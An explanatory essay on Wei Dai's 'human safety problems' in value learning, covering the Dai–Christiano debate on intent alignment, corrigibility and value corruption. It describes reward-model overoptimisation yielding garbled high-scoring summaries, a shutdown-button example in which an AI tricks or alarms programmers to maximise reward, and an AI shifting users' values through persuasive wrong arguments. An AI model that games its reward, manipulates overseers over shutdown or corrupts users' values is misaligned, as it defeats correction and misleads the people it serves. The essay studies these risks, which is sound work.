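# Human safety problems in value learning: whether aligning AI with a user is enough when the user's judgement can fail

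## What it means to align an AI system with a person

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Nobody can fully specify what people want, so most methods depend on *value learning*, in which an AI system infers it from people's choices, ratings, words or corrections. Human judgement then sets the system's standard, but that judgement is sometimes mistaken, inconsistent or easy to manipulate. In 2018 Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, gave the name "human safety problems" to the ways a person's judgement or values can fail much as an AI system fails. He argued that aligning a system with its user might leave these problems untouched or make them worse.

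### Learning from comparisons

One widely used form of value learning goes back to an experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to specify in a formula. The researchers showed a person pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of answers was enough to teach the robot the movement.

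Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same idea to train a language model to summarise posts from the website Reddit. They began by hiring labellers, who read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The researchers then fitted a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, the score. Fitting means adjusting the network until the gap between two scores predicts which summary the labeller chose:

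P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, the labeller is predicted to pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. In the last step, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the language model towards summaries that score well. No person rates anything in this step. The researchers also subtracted a penalty that grows as the language model's output drifts from what it wrote before the training, partly to keep it near the kind of text the reward model had learned to score.

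People preferred summaries from a small model trained this way to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77%, so a value learner needs some assumption about human error. In the robot experiment, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. That is reasonable for slips of attention, which average out over many answers. But if most labellers share a bias, collecting more answers won't remove it, and a reward model fitted to their choices will learn it as a preference.

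In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to a general assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI, the company that built the system. The contractors had to guess what each customer had meant. This arrangement separates the *overseer*, whose judgements train the system, from the *user*, whom the system serves once it is deployed. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the judgements by writing the labelling instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this process aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors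 and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of the alignment training for the company's Claude 4 models consisted of chat-based human feedback. Anthropic now trains its models on documents consistent with a written "constitution", examples of good answers to difficult questions, and a varied set of simulated environments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends, and several Claude models contributed to it. The standard therefore still comes largely from people, but more of it now comes from a few writers and less from many raters.

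### How a learned judge goes wrong

A reward model is used in place of human labellers, but it learns their preferences only from the summaries they saw. *Distributional shift* is a change from the situations in which a judge or system developed to situations unlike them. The shift can be harmless. When Stiennon and colleagues applied their larger reward model to news articles after training it on Reddit posts, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time without retraining, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

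An earlier reward model failed under a different shift. The researchers used it to train a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting, so that its score counted for more and more. People liked the summaries better after light training, but heavier training produced text unlike anything in the comparisons. People liked that text less, although the reward model predicted that they would like it more. With the heaviest training, its scores ran opposite to human preferences.

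An *adversarial example* is an input found by search that makes a judge or system give a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning is a search for high-scoring text, and in this experiment it found some that no careful reader would choose. One Reddit user complained that a landlord had left a fridge broken for a month. The overtrained model's summary began, "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a job hunt and a roommate's rent followed almost the same template, misspellings included, because the reward model scored that template highly whatever the post was about.

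People could easily see the damage because they were judging the output from outside the search, and nobody was optimising text against them with anything like the same force. Dai suggested in 2018 that human judgement has weak spots of the same kind. In the summarisation data, labellers agreed with each other on 70.8% of pairs written by the imitation-trained model, but on only 60.4% of pairs written by the model trained on their feedback. This is weak evidence that anyone's judgement was failing, because the second figure has a margin of about six points either way, and two good summaries may be harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones.

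### Trying to do what someone wants

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI and one of the developers of the comparison method, proposed a definition of alignment that does not depend on any training method. An AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This criterion became known as *intent alignment*. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant can be ignorant or clumsy and still be aligned with H.

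The phrase "what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* ("of what is said") and *de re* ("of the thing"). On the de dicto reading, the assistant aims at what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. On the de re reading, it aims at the particular thing that H does in fact want. In Christiano's example, A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A was trying to do what H wants on the de dicto reading but not on the de re reading, since it was pursuing apples and H wants oranges. Christiano means the de dicto reading, so he counts A as aligned. Conversely, an assistant that buys oranges because the orange seller pays it a commission has pursued the thing H wants but is not aligned with H.

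Christiano deliberately left many kinds of failure outside this definition. An aligned system may misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect, make moral and psychological errors, or even build an unaligned system while trying to build an aligned one. He wanted a term for the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, separate from the problem of working out which thing is right, partly because he thought the first more urgent. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the result as a division between motivation and competence. Under that division, a system that sincerely tries to help its user think, and in doing so persuades the user of something false, is still aligned, though it has shown a lack of competence.

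An aligned system still has to find out what H wants. It should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice of fruit matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying a question would be, though it can get this decision wrong too.

Christiano himself called the definition extremely imprecise. One difficulty is determining what a system is "trying" to do, since its aim may differ from the objective its developers trained it on. He pointed out that inferring aims this way fails for people: evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most humans do not try to maximise their number of descendants. A summariser trained on a reward model's scores might likewise end up aiming to inform readers, aiming to score well, or having nothing that deserves to be called an aim, and good behaviour in training is compatible with all three.

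He found "what H wants" even more troublesome, and regarded clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Suppose a system watches how someone behaves, makes a wrong assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their wishes, and gets a thoroughly false picture of what that person wants. We could describe the system as trying to do what the person wants and being mistaken, or as pursuing something else. Critics of the definition have asked where the line between the two is, and the wording does not settle it. This hardly matters if A is wrong about whether H wants apples or oranges, since H will complain and A will learn, but it matters more when H cannot tell that anything has gone wrong.

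### Accepting correction

A well-meaning AI system can still be wrong, so it needs someone who can correct it. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction and to help its overseers stay informed and in charge. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for it. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports that they have broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

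Soares and colleagues use the example of a shutdown button, which is harder to get right than it looks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system chooses whatever action has the highest expected value. It gets 10 units for carrying on with its task and 2 for shutting down when told to, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. If it leaves them alone, its expected value is 6. If it can trick them out of pressing the button and lose only 1 unit by doing so, it gets 9, so it will trick them. If shutting down is instead worth 50, leaving the programmers alone has an expected value of 30, while alarming them into pressing the button gets the system 50, so it has a reason to do something alarming. In this simple set-up, making the two outcomes equally valuable removes the incentive to steer the programmers either way, but Soares and colleagues knew of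 no design that met all their requirements.

Christiano's 2017 essay, also titled *Corrigibility*, used the word in the broadest sense, for an AI that helps people find and fix their mistakes in building it, stay informed about its behaviour, clarify their own preferences and keep effective control of their resources. He argued that a system acting on its overseer's present preferences would

turn off when the overseer pressed the button because the overseer wanted it to, without any balancing of rewards. It could predict this preference, and people's dislike of being lied to, without a deep understanding of human values.

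Later accounts keep the same core idea. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The first aim listed in Anthropic's constitution is for its current models to be "broadly safe", meaning they do not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. But a system cannot advise people without influencing them, and deciding which influence is inappropriate requires a view of when a person's judgement is working as it should. The overseer also has to notice the system's mistakes in order to correct them.

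### Work too hard for one person to judge

Noticing mistakes becomes difficult when the work is beyond the overseer, as with economic policy or the security of a large computer network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes *iterated amplification* for such tasks. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of the current AI system, and combines their answers. The next version of the system learns to produce the combined answer by itself. Copies of that version then help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In its first tests, the method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. But a hand-coded program played the person's part, so the tests don't show whether people can break up real problems this way. The process also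 has no outside measure of a good answer, so what counts as good is implicit in how the person divides the questions and combines the answers.

If alignment succeeds, a user has a capable assistant that sincerely tries to do what they want and accepts their corrections. But the user may face a choice unlike any they have met before, or may believe a bad argument, and the assistant will help them act on their judgement even if it is wrong. Christiano places such dangers outside alignment, but he takes them seriously. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he said he was scared that humanity's long deliberation about what it wants could go wrong once machines do much of the thinking. He also observed that people who have gone down a bad path are "by construction" happy with where they are.

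## The argument that human judgement fails in new situations

Dai set out his worry about aligned assistants in two short forum posts in 2018. Engineers already knew that machine-learning systems have trouble with distributional shift and adversarial examples, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be free of the same trouble. His argument has four steps:

1. People's values took shape in a narrow range of situations.
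2. Systems that learn from a narrow range of situations tend to behave badly outside it.
3. People are probably no exception. Parts of the brain resemble machine-learning systems, and evolution "designed" them with little foresight.
4. A capable AI changes people's situations quickly, so it can take them outside the range where their values work, even while it sincerely tries to help.

Dai illustrated the first step with a computer game. Suppose creatures that seem to be sentient evolve inside the game by accident. Is it all right to switch the game off? Does it help to save it first if you never plan to resume it? If two identical copies are running, may you stop one? Dai thought that people could not trust their gut feelings on such questions, because those feelings formed in a world where nothing like this came up. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default either, since it might use resources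 that could do more good elsewhere.

Dai also described the problem in terms of a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. In his example, the user is itself an AI that has learned only part of its utility function. It scores a narrow range of outcomes reasonably, but outside that range it gives a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses. A second AI tries to help this user by looking for the outcome with the highest score, and ends up outside that range. The helper still counts as aligned under a definition of alignment that ignores the user's own flaws, and he expected many people to find that unacceptable.

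A made-up example shows why a more capable helper is more likely to end up there. Suppose the best familiar option is worth 10, and the user scores it correctly. Unfamiliar options are worth 0 on average, and the user scores them at random, on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If the helper looks at one unfamiliar option, there is a 16% chance that it outscores the familiar one. With ten, the chance that at least one does is 82%, and with a hundred it is practically certain. The user then happily gives up something worth 10 for something worth 0 on average. This result assumes that the user guesses instead of admitting ignorance, and that the guesses carry no information. Dai's critics questioned both assumptions.

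### How a helpful AI could corrupt its user's values

*Value corruption* is a change in someone's values through a process they would reject on informed reflection. Dai thought an aligned AI might cause it by accident if it gave people power, or put them in new circumstances, faster than they could develop morally. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give nearly random answers.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo restated the concern about power in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), without necessarily endorsing it. On this view no human is "safe", because giving absolute power to any one person, however altruistic, would not lead to a good long-term future. The everyday version of the argument is that power corrupts, and that people behave morally partly to look good to others. Ngo thought a subtler version was stronger. We can usually treat people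 as rational agents with goals, but this stops working in extreme cases such as addictive stimuli and strange moral predicaments, which suggests that human values are somewhat incoherent. Ngo also gave the extreme case of running his own brain for a billion years, which he thought would very likely shift his values in ways his original self would not endorse.

A comment quoted in Issawiki's short reference note *Human safety problem* suggests that people are friendly largely because friendliness helps them cooperate with others of similar power, and that their friendliness often breaks down when they gain a lot more power. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated typical human friendliness would turn unfriendly as it became powerful, even if nobody had manipulated it.

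The evidence for this is limited. Nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so nobody has seen what a person would do with it. There have been many cruel rulers, but it is hard to tell whether power changed them or they sought power because of what they already wanted. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, allows for both possibilities in the entry "Power corrupts (or reveals)". If power corrupts, an AI could protect its user's values by handing over power slowly. That wouldn't help if power only reveals values the user already had, and an AI that has understood those values perfectly will help the user do things that are terrible for everyone else.

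One response is to entrust the future to a group instead of one person. Ngo accepted that a committee would be less erratic than an individual, but said that as it grows it runs into the familiar problems of democracy. He also doubted that any known institution would stay robust for thousands of years. That doubt has much less force over the next few decades. A reader of Dai's 2025 list thought the more important problem was political, because a small elite may no longer need the rest of humanity once AI can do everyone's work. Rules that stopped such an elite from forming would also limit what any one person with corrupted values could do.

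Dai's other examples don't require the user to have unusual power. An AI could create options that some part of our motivation cannot resist, such as much stronger forms of video game or social media addiction. A person might choose such an option every day and still wish it didn't exist. A table on Issawiki, labelled "speculative", pairs drug addiction with *reward hacking*, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

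An AI could also do harm while trying to find out what its user likes. If it proposes thousands of things and keeps whichever gets the warmest response, it is running the same kind of search that produced the garbled summary about the landlord's fridge. People could see from that text that the reward model had made a mistake, but when the user's own response is the measure, the user may notice nothing wrong.

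Dai's last example is moral and philosophical argument. At the user's request, or in a sincere attempt to help, an AI could produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A user who accepts one will endorse their new values and won't complain, so an assistant that relies on complaints to discover its errors will keep producing such arguments. Experiments can measure how often an AI changes people's minds, but measuring how often it misleads them requires someone to know the right answer.

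Dai accepted that new addictions and other dangerous technologies would arrive without AI. He was worried that AI would speed them up more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them. In his toy example, nobody has yet invented nuclear weapons, and someone builds an aligned AI that is very good at developing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. If several countries have access to it, nuclear weapons arrive sooner relative to every other kind of progress, although everyone would have preferred that nobody develop them. Each country's AI has done what its users asked. (Dai's second neglected problem was the deliberate manipulation of people's values by rival AIs, which would exploit many of the same weaknesses.)

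### What Dai asked of AI designers

Dai concluded that designers should not start by assuming that people are safe. He had in mind arguments that start with a trustworthy team of people, show that adding an AI trained by the team keeps it trustworthy, and repeat the step with more and more powerful AIs. Iterated amplification roughly follows this pattern. If the original team's judgement fails in the situations that the later AIs bring about, the conclusion can be false even if the reasoning at every step is sound.

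He thought designers were also obliged to check whether their approach makes human safety problems worse than another approach would. An aligned AI might lead to a worse future than using technology to make people more intelligent would, and he wanted designers to prevent at least that.

The same work offered designers an opportunity to build AIs that are safe from the ground up and transfer power to them from people who probably aren't. Alternatively, designers could use AI to strengthen the safeguards that people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection. To take over decisions safely, an AI would need to understand better than we do what is worth doing. An AI that supports reflection can leave the decisions to people, but it has to influence their thinking without corrupting it.

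Shah doubted that anyone could build the more independent kind of AI. He pointed out that people have spent thousands of years trying to work out what is good without reaching much consensus, and he found it hard to imagine a system that would outdo that effort without relying on human judgement. Dai replied that this effort was a tiny fraction of the thinking that could be done in the universe. Dai was also pessimistic, but because he expected someone to build an unsafe AI before anyone had worked out how to do better.

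### Whether people fail as machines do

Shah agreed that the problems were real, but thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments. But people can also reason explicitly and recognise the limits of what they know, so they should be able to notice when a case is strange and slow down, which an image classifier can't do unless someone builds in that ability.

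Dai answered that explicit reasoning also has adversarial examples, namely persuasive but wrong arguments. With enough time and friendly discussion, people might eventually reason their way to the right judgements, though perhaps only the small fraction who are especially good at it, and until then their reasoning can often be wrong. Shah agreed on balance, but pointed out that the adversarial examples that fool machine-learning systems lie very close to their training data, whereas human reasoning has worked well in environments far from the ones in which people evolved.

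That difference counts against the idea that people become helpless as soon as their surroundings change. But human reasoning has worked best where people get clear feedback on their mistakes. If an engineer reasons badly about a bridge, it may fall down. Moral reasoning has no comparable test, and the lack of consensus that Shah described is a reason to doubt that moral reasoning has generalised as well as engineering has.

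Evidence from vision gives the analogy some support. In one experiment, neurons from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, were about as vulnerable to worst-case images as artificial neurons in a network trained on adversarial examples. A comment on the forum post *ironing out the squiggles* cites research on "perceptual wormholes", which are small changes to an image that alter what people see in it. The commenter took this as a sign that humans are not fully robust either, and found it "scary" that human values might have adversarial examples too. However, these experiments are about recognising objects, and a person can misidentify an object without any change in their values.

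People might be safer if their intuition could correct mistakes in their reasoning, and vice versa. A forum user called cousin_it argued that reflection is dangerous and that instinct guards against it. For example, someone may conclude from a grand theory that we must kill a class of people to bring about a golden age, yet feel that this is wrong. Dai first replied with the example of the computer game, where instinct is unreliable, but he came to think of the two as checks on each other. We feel confused when they conflict, which is a useful warning, but it isn't clear what someone who is confused about their own values can safely do.

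The check can also fail. People often reason towards what they already want to believe, so intuition and reasoning go wrong in the same direction, and sometimes one is so confident that it overrides the other. Dai thought the check often protects people from manipulation by other people, with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible exceptions, but he doubted that it would hold against a much stronger search for weaknesses. He asked whether anyone had tried a similar cross-check in machine learning. Shah replied that an adversarial example for one neural network tends to fool networks with different designs too, so combining them mostly doesn't help, although methods quite unlike deep learning seemed more robust. Intuition and reasoning may differ more than two neural networks do, but the person using them usually prefers one answer, which can bias both.

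Another reader doubted that values behave randomly in strange situations, and expected to be indifferent between two completely alien outcomes. Dai partly agreed. He suggested that our values apply to our mental models of the world and not directly to the world, so we can't evaluate a situation that is too alien for us to model. The risk is then greatest in situations that are familiar enough to produce a confident judgement and strange enough to make it wrong. Dai added that the mental processes that build these models can probably be fooled too. He suggested that many ineffective charities are in effect adversarial examples for the part of the brain that estimates how much we are helping others. This can happen without anyone designing it, because appeals that bring in donations tend to survive whether or not the work does any good.

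Christiano asked what the analogy added. He said that almost everyone agrees people behave badly in response to some inputs, and that the problem and the available solutions are quite different from those in machine learning. For example, an engineer can retrain a classifier on the images that fooled it but can't do the same with a user. Dai replied that the analogy had changed his estimate of how common the failures are. He had thought of them as like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small region that is hard to define, with "a lot of bad behavior all around that region".

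Everyday life provides little evidence about whether human judgement fails only rarely or is sensible only in a small region of situations, because people spend most of their time in familiar situations and would seem sensible either way. If failures are rare, an assistant can learn the known weak spots, such as flattery and gambling, and avoid them. If the sensible region is small, almost any large change is risky, and the assistant has to know where the region ends before it leads anyone that far.

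Shah suggested that an AI could gradually expand what it does and get people's approval before doing anything that would seem crazy to them. People would deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large impact. Dai thought this was harder than it sounds, because the AI's questions are also inputs that could make a person's judgement fail. In a passage that Issawiki reproduces, he told Shah to think of a human as "a really badly designed AI", one that is full of security holes and has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. The AI would have to break a dangerous question into smaller ones that the person could safely consider, then infer from the answers what they would say about the whole. If it did this badly, it might corrupt the person or misread what they would approve of.

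Neither side offered a measurement of how far human values can be trusted outside familiar situations. Dai has said he would love to see empirical research on how much of a problem this is.

### How Dai restated the problem in 2025

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai grouped these concerns under "human-AI safety", which covers extinction-level dangers and risks of vast suffering that arise from the interaction between human nature and AI design. The list still includes distributional shift as a source of human safety problems. The entry on power now includes specific settings, such as control over future space colonies or vast virtual environments. A single entry covers both intentional and unintentional manipulation of people by AI.

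Other entries go beyond the 2018 argument. One, "morality is scary", is that human morality is often the product of status games that amplify random aspects of people's values, sometimes with frightening results. Dai also listed conflicts between different people's values, and values such as status that one person can satisfy only if another does not. None of these problems depends on a new situation or a comparison with machine learning. If ordinary moral life already goes wrong in this way, keeping people in familiar circumstances would not be enough to make their judgement safe. Discussion with other people would also be a less dependable remedy, because the status games take place there.

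The list followed Dai's post from the same month, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which argued that obscure problems deserved more attention. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but they may well release one with a serious problem they can't see. Solving the well-understood problems can therefore do harm by bringing the release forward and leaving less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concluded that making an obscure problem clear to decision-makers was almost as good as solving it. He wrote the list partly because several readers had asked for examples.

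One reader questioned whether leaders hold back when they can see a problem. The reader noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, about a week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will release systems with problems that everyone can see, explaining obscure problems to them will achieve less than Dai hoped. Another reader thought that progress on well-understood problems often makes the obscure ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example.

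Dai admitted that he felt somewhat hopeless about explaining so many problems to so many people. He thought it might be easier to explain them to future AI advisers, who could help decision-makers see what they were missing. Many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and the people they advise would have to recognise sound arguments.

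## The argument for solving alignment to the user first

Christiano accepts much of what Dai said about people, and agrees that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But unlike Dai, he thinks the urgent task for researchers is to build AI that tries to do what its operator wants. He considers failures of the operator's own judgement a separate problem that needs different techniques and, for now, fewer people working on it.

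### Why Christiano kept the definition narrow

Christiano called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment" at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Dai preferred a broader definition, which he believed someone at MIRI had written. By that definition, alignment is the whole task of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. An AI that faithfully helps its user carry out a harmful wish would therefore not be aligned.

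Christiano objected that the broad definition covers too much. An AI that predicts the world better will tend to produce better outcomes, so improving its predictions might count as alignment research, and "alignment" would no longer distinguish a well-meaning AI from a capable one. The definition also covers problems people would face without AI, which he compared to including unsolved problems in physics. The larger goal already had a name, "beneficial AI".

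He also wanted to study the two problems separately because they call for different work. Understanding how people's values change means looking at social pressures, economic competition and how arguments spread. If researchers group this work with the training of AI systems, they will find it harder to compare how much each matters.

Dai found the division useful but thought it made some problems sound less pressing by classing them as "competence", including helping people understand their values and defending those values against manipulation. He also feared that people who heard a researcher express optimism about "alignment" would think the broader problem was nearly solved. Christiano conceded that a definition is a bad way to settle priorities. He said his narrow definition was meant to identify one high-priority problem, not all of them. The later name "intent alignment" removes much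 of the confusion, but the disagreement about what is urgent remains.

Under this definition, an aligned AI should try to do more than satisfy its user's passing wishes, because Christiano uses "want" to mean a hard-to-define idealisation of what someone wants. An assistant therefore makes a mistake if it fails to mention something that would completely change the user's mind. But an AI that tries to serve these idealised wants and fails is still aligned, and Dai was worried about this kind of failure.

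### The overseer and the user

People have two roles in iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI on work too hard for one person to judge. Overseers have to train corrigible reasoning, because nobody understands it well enough to write it down. The finished AI then has to help a user get what they "really" want, which it can learn only from the user.

An overseer's errors affect the AI's training, so Christiano counts them as part of the intent alignment problem. Developers can train overseers to make fewer errors. Most human weaknesses cannot be removed, so developers can also design the training process to withstand the errors that remain. A good enough theory of corrigible reasoning might let developers do without overseers in this role.

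Developers cannot do the same with the user. They can't replace a user with a highly trained supervisor, because the user's wants are what the AI is there to serve. Christiano suggested other measures for this role:

- learning more about how deliberation works and what corrupts it
- building AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want
- changing institutions and defaults
- giving more influence to wise people

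Most of these concern psychologists, lawmakers and voters as much as AI researchers, which supports his claim that the problem needs different techniques. The last is also hard to do fairly, because people with different values will disagree about who is wise.

Dai asked whom the AI would be corrigible to under this arrangement. Christiano imagined the overseer as an engineer at Google and the user as Alice, a visitor to Google's website. During training, the engineer answers questions about what the AI should do to be corrigible to Alice. Dai pointed out that this is a limited kind of corrigibility, because the AI would not give Alice its source code, let her modify it, or help her break into a bank. He thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" was a better description. Christiano accepted that the engineers' imperfect motives would make the AI imperfectly corrigible to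 Alice.

The example also shows that the two roles are hard to separate, because the engineer decides what counts as helping Alice. The engineer could train the AI to warn her when a request might change her values in ways she would regret, or to comply without comment. Another participant in the discussion inferred that overseers could have the AI work on removing the user's weaknesses, though harm might occur before the AI was capable enough to do so. Protecting users therefore depends partly on how developers train AI, even if no training of the AI will make Alice a reliable judge.

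### How much more urgent?

Christiano said his reasons for putting alignment first were "entirely quantitative". In 2018 he saw a better than one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years, measured in experienced rather than calendar time. He thought alignment failures would then destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. A one-in-three chance of losing 20% is an expected loss of just under 7%, or about 0.3% per subjective year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about ten times less cost-effective.

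He also sketched the best case he could for the other side. People's values may be so sensitive to their surroundings that change within one generation could halve the value of the future. There is perhaps a 50% chance that AI speeds up such change far more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to prevent it. The case also requires that better understanding make a difference in practice, and that researchers be able to achieve it before AI makes their work obsolete.

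Such a case depends on every step being true. A 50% chance of halving the value of the future is an expected loss of 25%. If three further steps each had a 50% chance of being true, a figure invented for illustration, the expected loss would fall to about 3%. That is still not negligible, and it depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

Christiano had two more specific doubts. First, he thought that people who cared about the problem already had a fair idea of how to avoid it once alignment was solved. They could let their values develop slowly, apart from the fast-moving world in which their AI competes for resources. In an extreme version, a person lives in isolation, or even in cold storage, reflects at their own pace, and takes control of their resources when they are ready. Second, he thought that most people don't care how their values change, so research on protecting values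 would do little for them.

Dai drew the opposite conclusion from people's indifference. If users have no strong views about how their values develop, AI designers have more influence over that development, and persuading a fairly small number of designers is easier than persuading everyone who will use their products. He considered well-motivated AI that corrupts values about as dangerous as badly motivated AI, and put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within the same 20 years.

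Dai and Christiano disagreed less about how to allocate researchers. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers on AI motivation and none, as far as he knew, on value corruption. He argued that even if the risk from value corruption were ten times smaller, at least two people should be working on it. Christiano agreed with the ratio and said he would be happy to fund the work. Christiano's estimate therefore supported putting most researchers on alignment, but not leaving value corruption until alignment was solved.

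A reader of *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* has since proposed ranking problems like Dai's by trying to tell a plausible story in which each one causes a catastrophe even though the AI is corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense. On this view, the longer a problem goes without such a story, the more likely it is that leaving it unsolved won't cause a catastrophe. The test is fair, but it works better for sudden disasters than for gradual changes in values, which the people affected may never regard as a catastrophe.

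### Whether an aligned AI would protect its user

If a user doesn't want their values corrupted, an AI that is trying to do what the user wants should try not to corrupt them. Christiano expected such an AI to look for ways to minimise its unwanted effects on people's values, though it might do this imperfectly. It could also be cautious about irreversible commitments, as a careful person would be.

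*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) questioned whether an AI could do this without first working out what people truly value. It described an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet can tilt the decision by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A fair selection seems better, but it is unclear what standard of fairness the valet should use, because the billionaire claims to care only about kindness and the valet knows that he also values flattery.

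The valet's task is even harder if the billionaire wants to give to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. The valet could emphasize administrative costs, animals or the billionaire's own community. Each choice fits the billionaire's undeveloped values but would leave him with somewhat different values afterward. Armstrong concluded that a list of forbidden techniques is not enough, because an AI might get the same result as a forbidden technique through a gentle and enjoyable conversation.

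Christiano answered that the test should be what the AI is trying to achieve. Suppose he asks his AI about the purpose of a conversation, and it replies that it wants to make him believe X. He can tell it that he doesn't want to be influenced that way, and a corrigible AI will stop. If the answer is evasive, further questions are likely to expose an inconsistency unless the AI lies elaborately. He hoped this would clearly distinguish corrigible AIs from others, since an AI that lies so elaborately is plainly not corrigible.

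This test would catch an AI with a hidden aim if the questioner was skilful enough. Armstrong warned that truthful answers can mislead too. The valet could truthfully say that he was helping his employer write the will as well as possible.

In Dai's counterexample, an AI openly tells its user that they should probably value X and offers to go through the main arguments on both sides. The AI is sincere and has no hidden aim, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. It also tries to present the arguments clearly, which incidentally makes them very convincing. The user can ask any number of questions, receive honest answers and still end up with a wrong belief.

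Christiano didn't claim that corrigibility would prevent this. His goal was an AI that changes its user's values in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than after ordinary reflection. People make moral mistakes when they think alone, and he did not expect any AI to eliminate them. Dai replied that he wanted an AI at least as competent at moral philosophy as at science, technology and persuasion, not a perfect one.

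Christiano has argued that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible AI will help its overseer correct its remaining faults, so it tends to become more corrigible. But an AI that changes its user's values also changes what the user will regard as a fault, so the user may not correct it. Dai asked whether the AI should answer to the original user or the current one. Christiano chose the current user, because otherwise there would be no such basin. Dai pointed out that the AI can then move the basin by changing the user's values.

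How far the user's values drift depends on whether the AI's errors tend to push them in the same direction. Suppose an AI gives its user 50 important pieces of advice, and each shifts the user's values by one unit in a direction that the user didn't want beforehand but accepts afterwards. If the errors are random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the user typically ends up about 7 units from the start. If they all push the same way, the user ends up 50 units away. An AI with a consistent bias could therefore move someone a long way without making a large mistake, and after each step the user would see less reason to complain. Christiano agreed that guarding against this kind of drift was a separate task from making the AI corrigible, and gave it a lower priority.

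### Older problems and later help

Christiano also thought the corruption of values was a much older problem than AI. New jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and the decline of religion have all changed people's values over the last few centuries. He thought it plausible that these developments had caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI would. Dai expected AI to differ in scale, because superintelligent systems would eventually mediate most contact between people.

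Even if the problem is old, AI researchers may be well placed to help with it. Dai thought they had a reason to work on any problem that good AI design could ease, even if AI did not cause it. Shah thought the problem's age was a weak reason to expect solutions from outside AI. Dai didn't see why it was a reason at all, and Shah's argument does seem to need more support.

The most practical reason to delay work on human safety problems is that later AI could help with it. Shah asked why an overseer and a corrigible AI couldn't work together on whatever solution looked best, since any approach people could pursue now should be easier with such an assistant. Dai replied that AI might be much better at technology than at philosophy, and would then worsen the problem faster than it helped solve it. Dai also argued that any corruption that occurred before people adopted a safer design would probably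 persist, because those affected would no longer want to undo it.

The plan also needs a period in which AI is good enough to do the research but not yet powerful enough to cause the harm. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no clear gap between AI that can do safety research and powerful AI in large-scale use. It also points out that institutions adapt much more slowly than AI develops. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100, even though it had strong reasons to care about safety.

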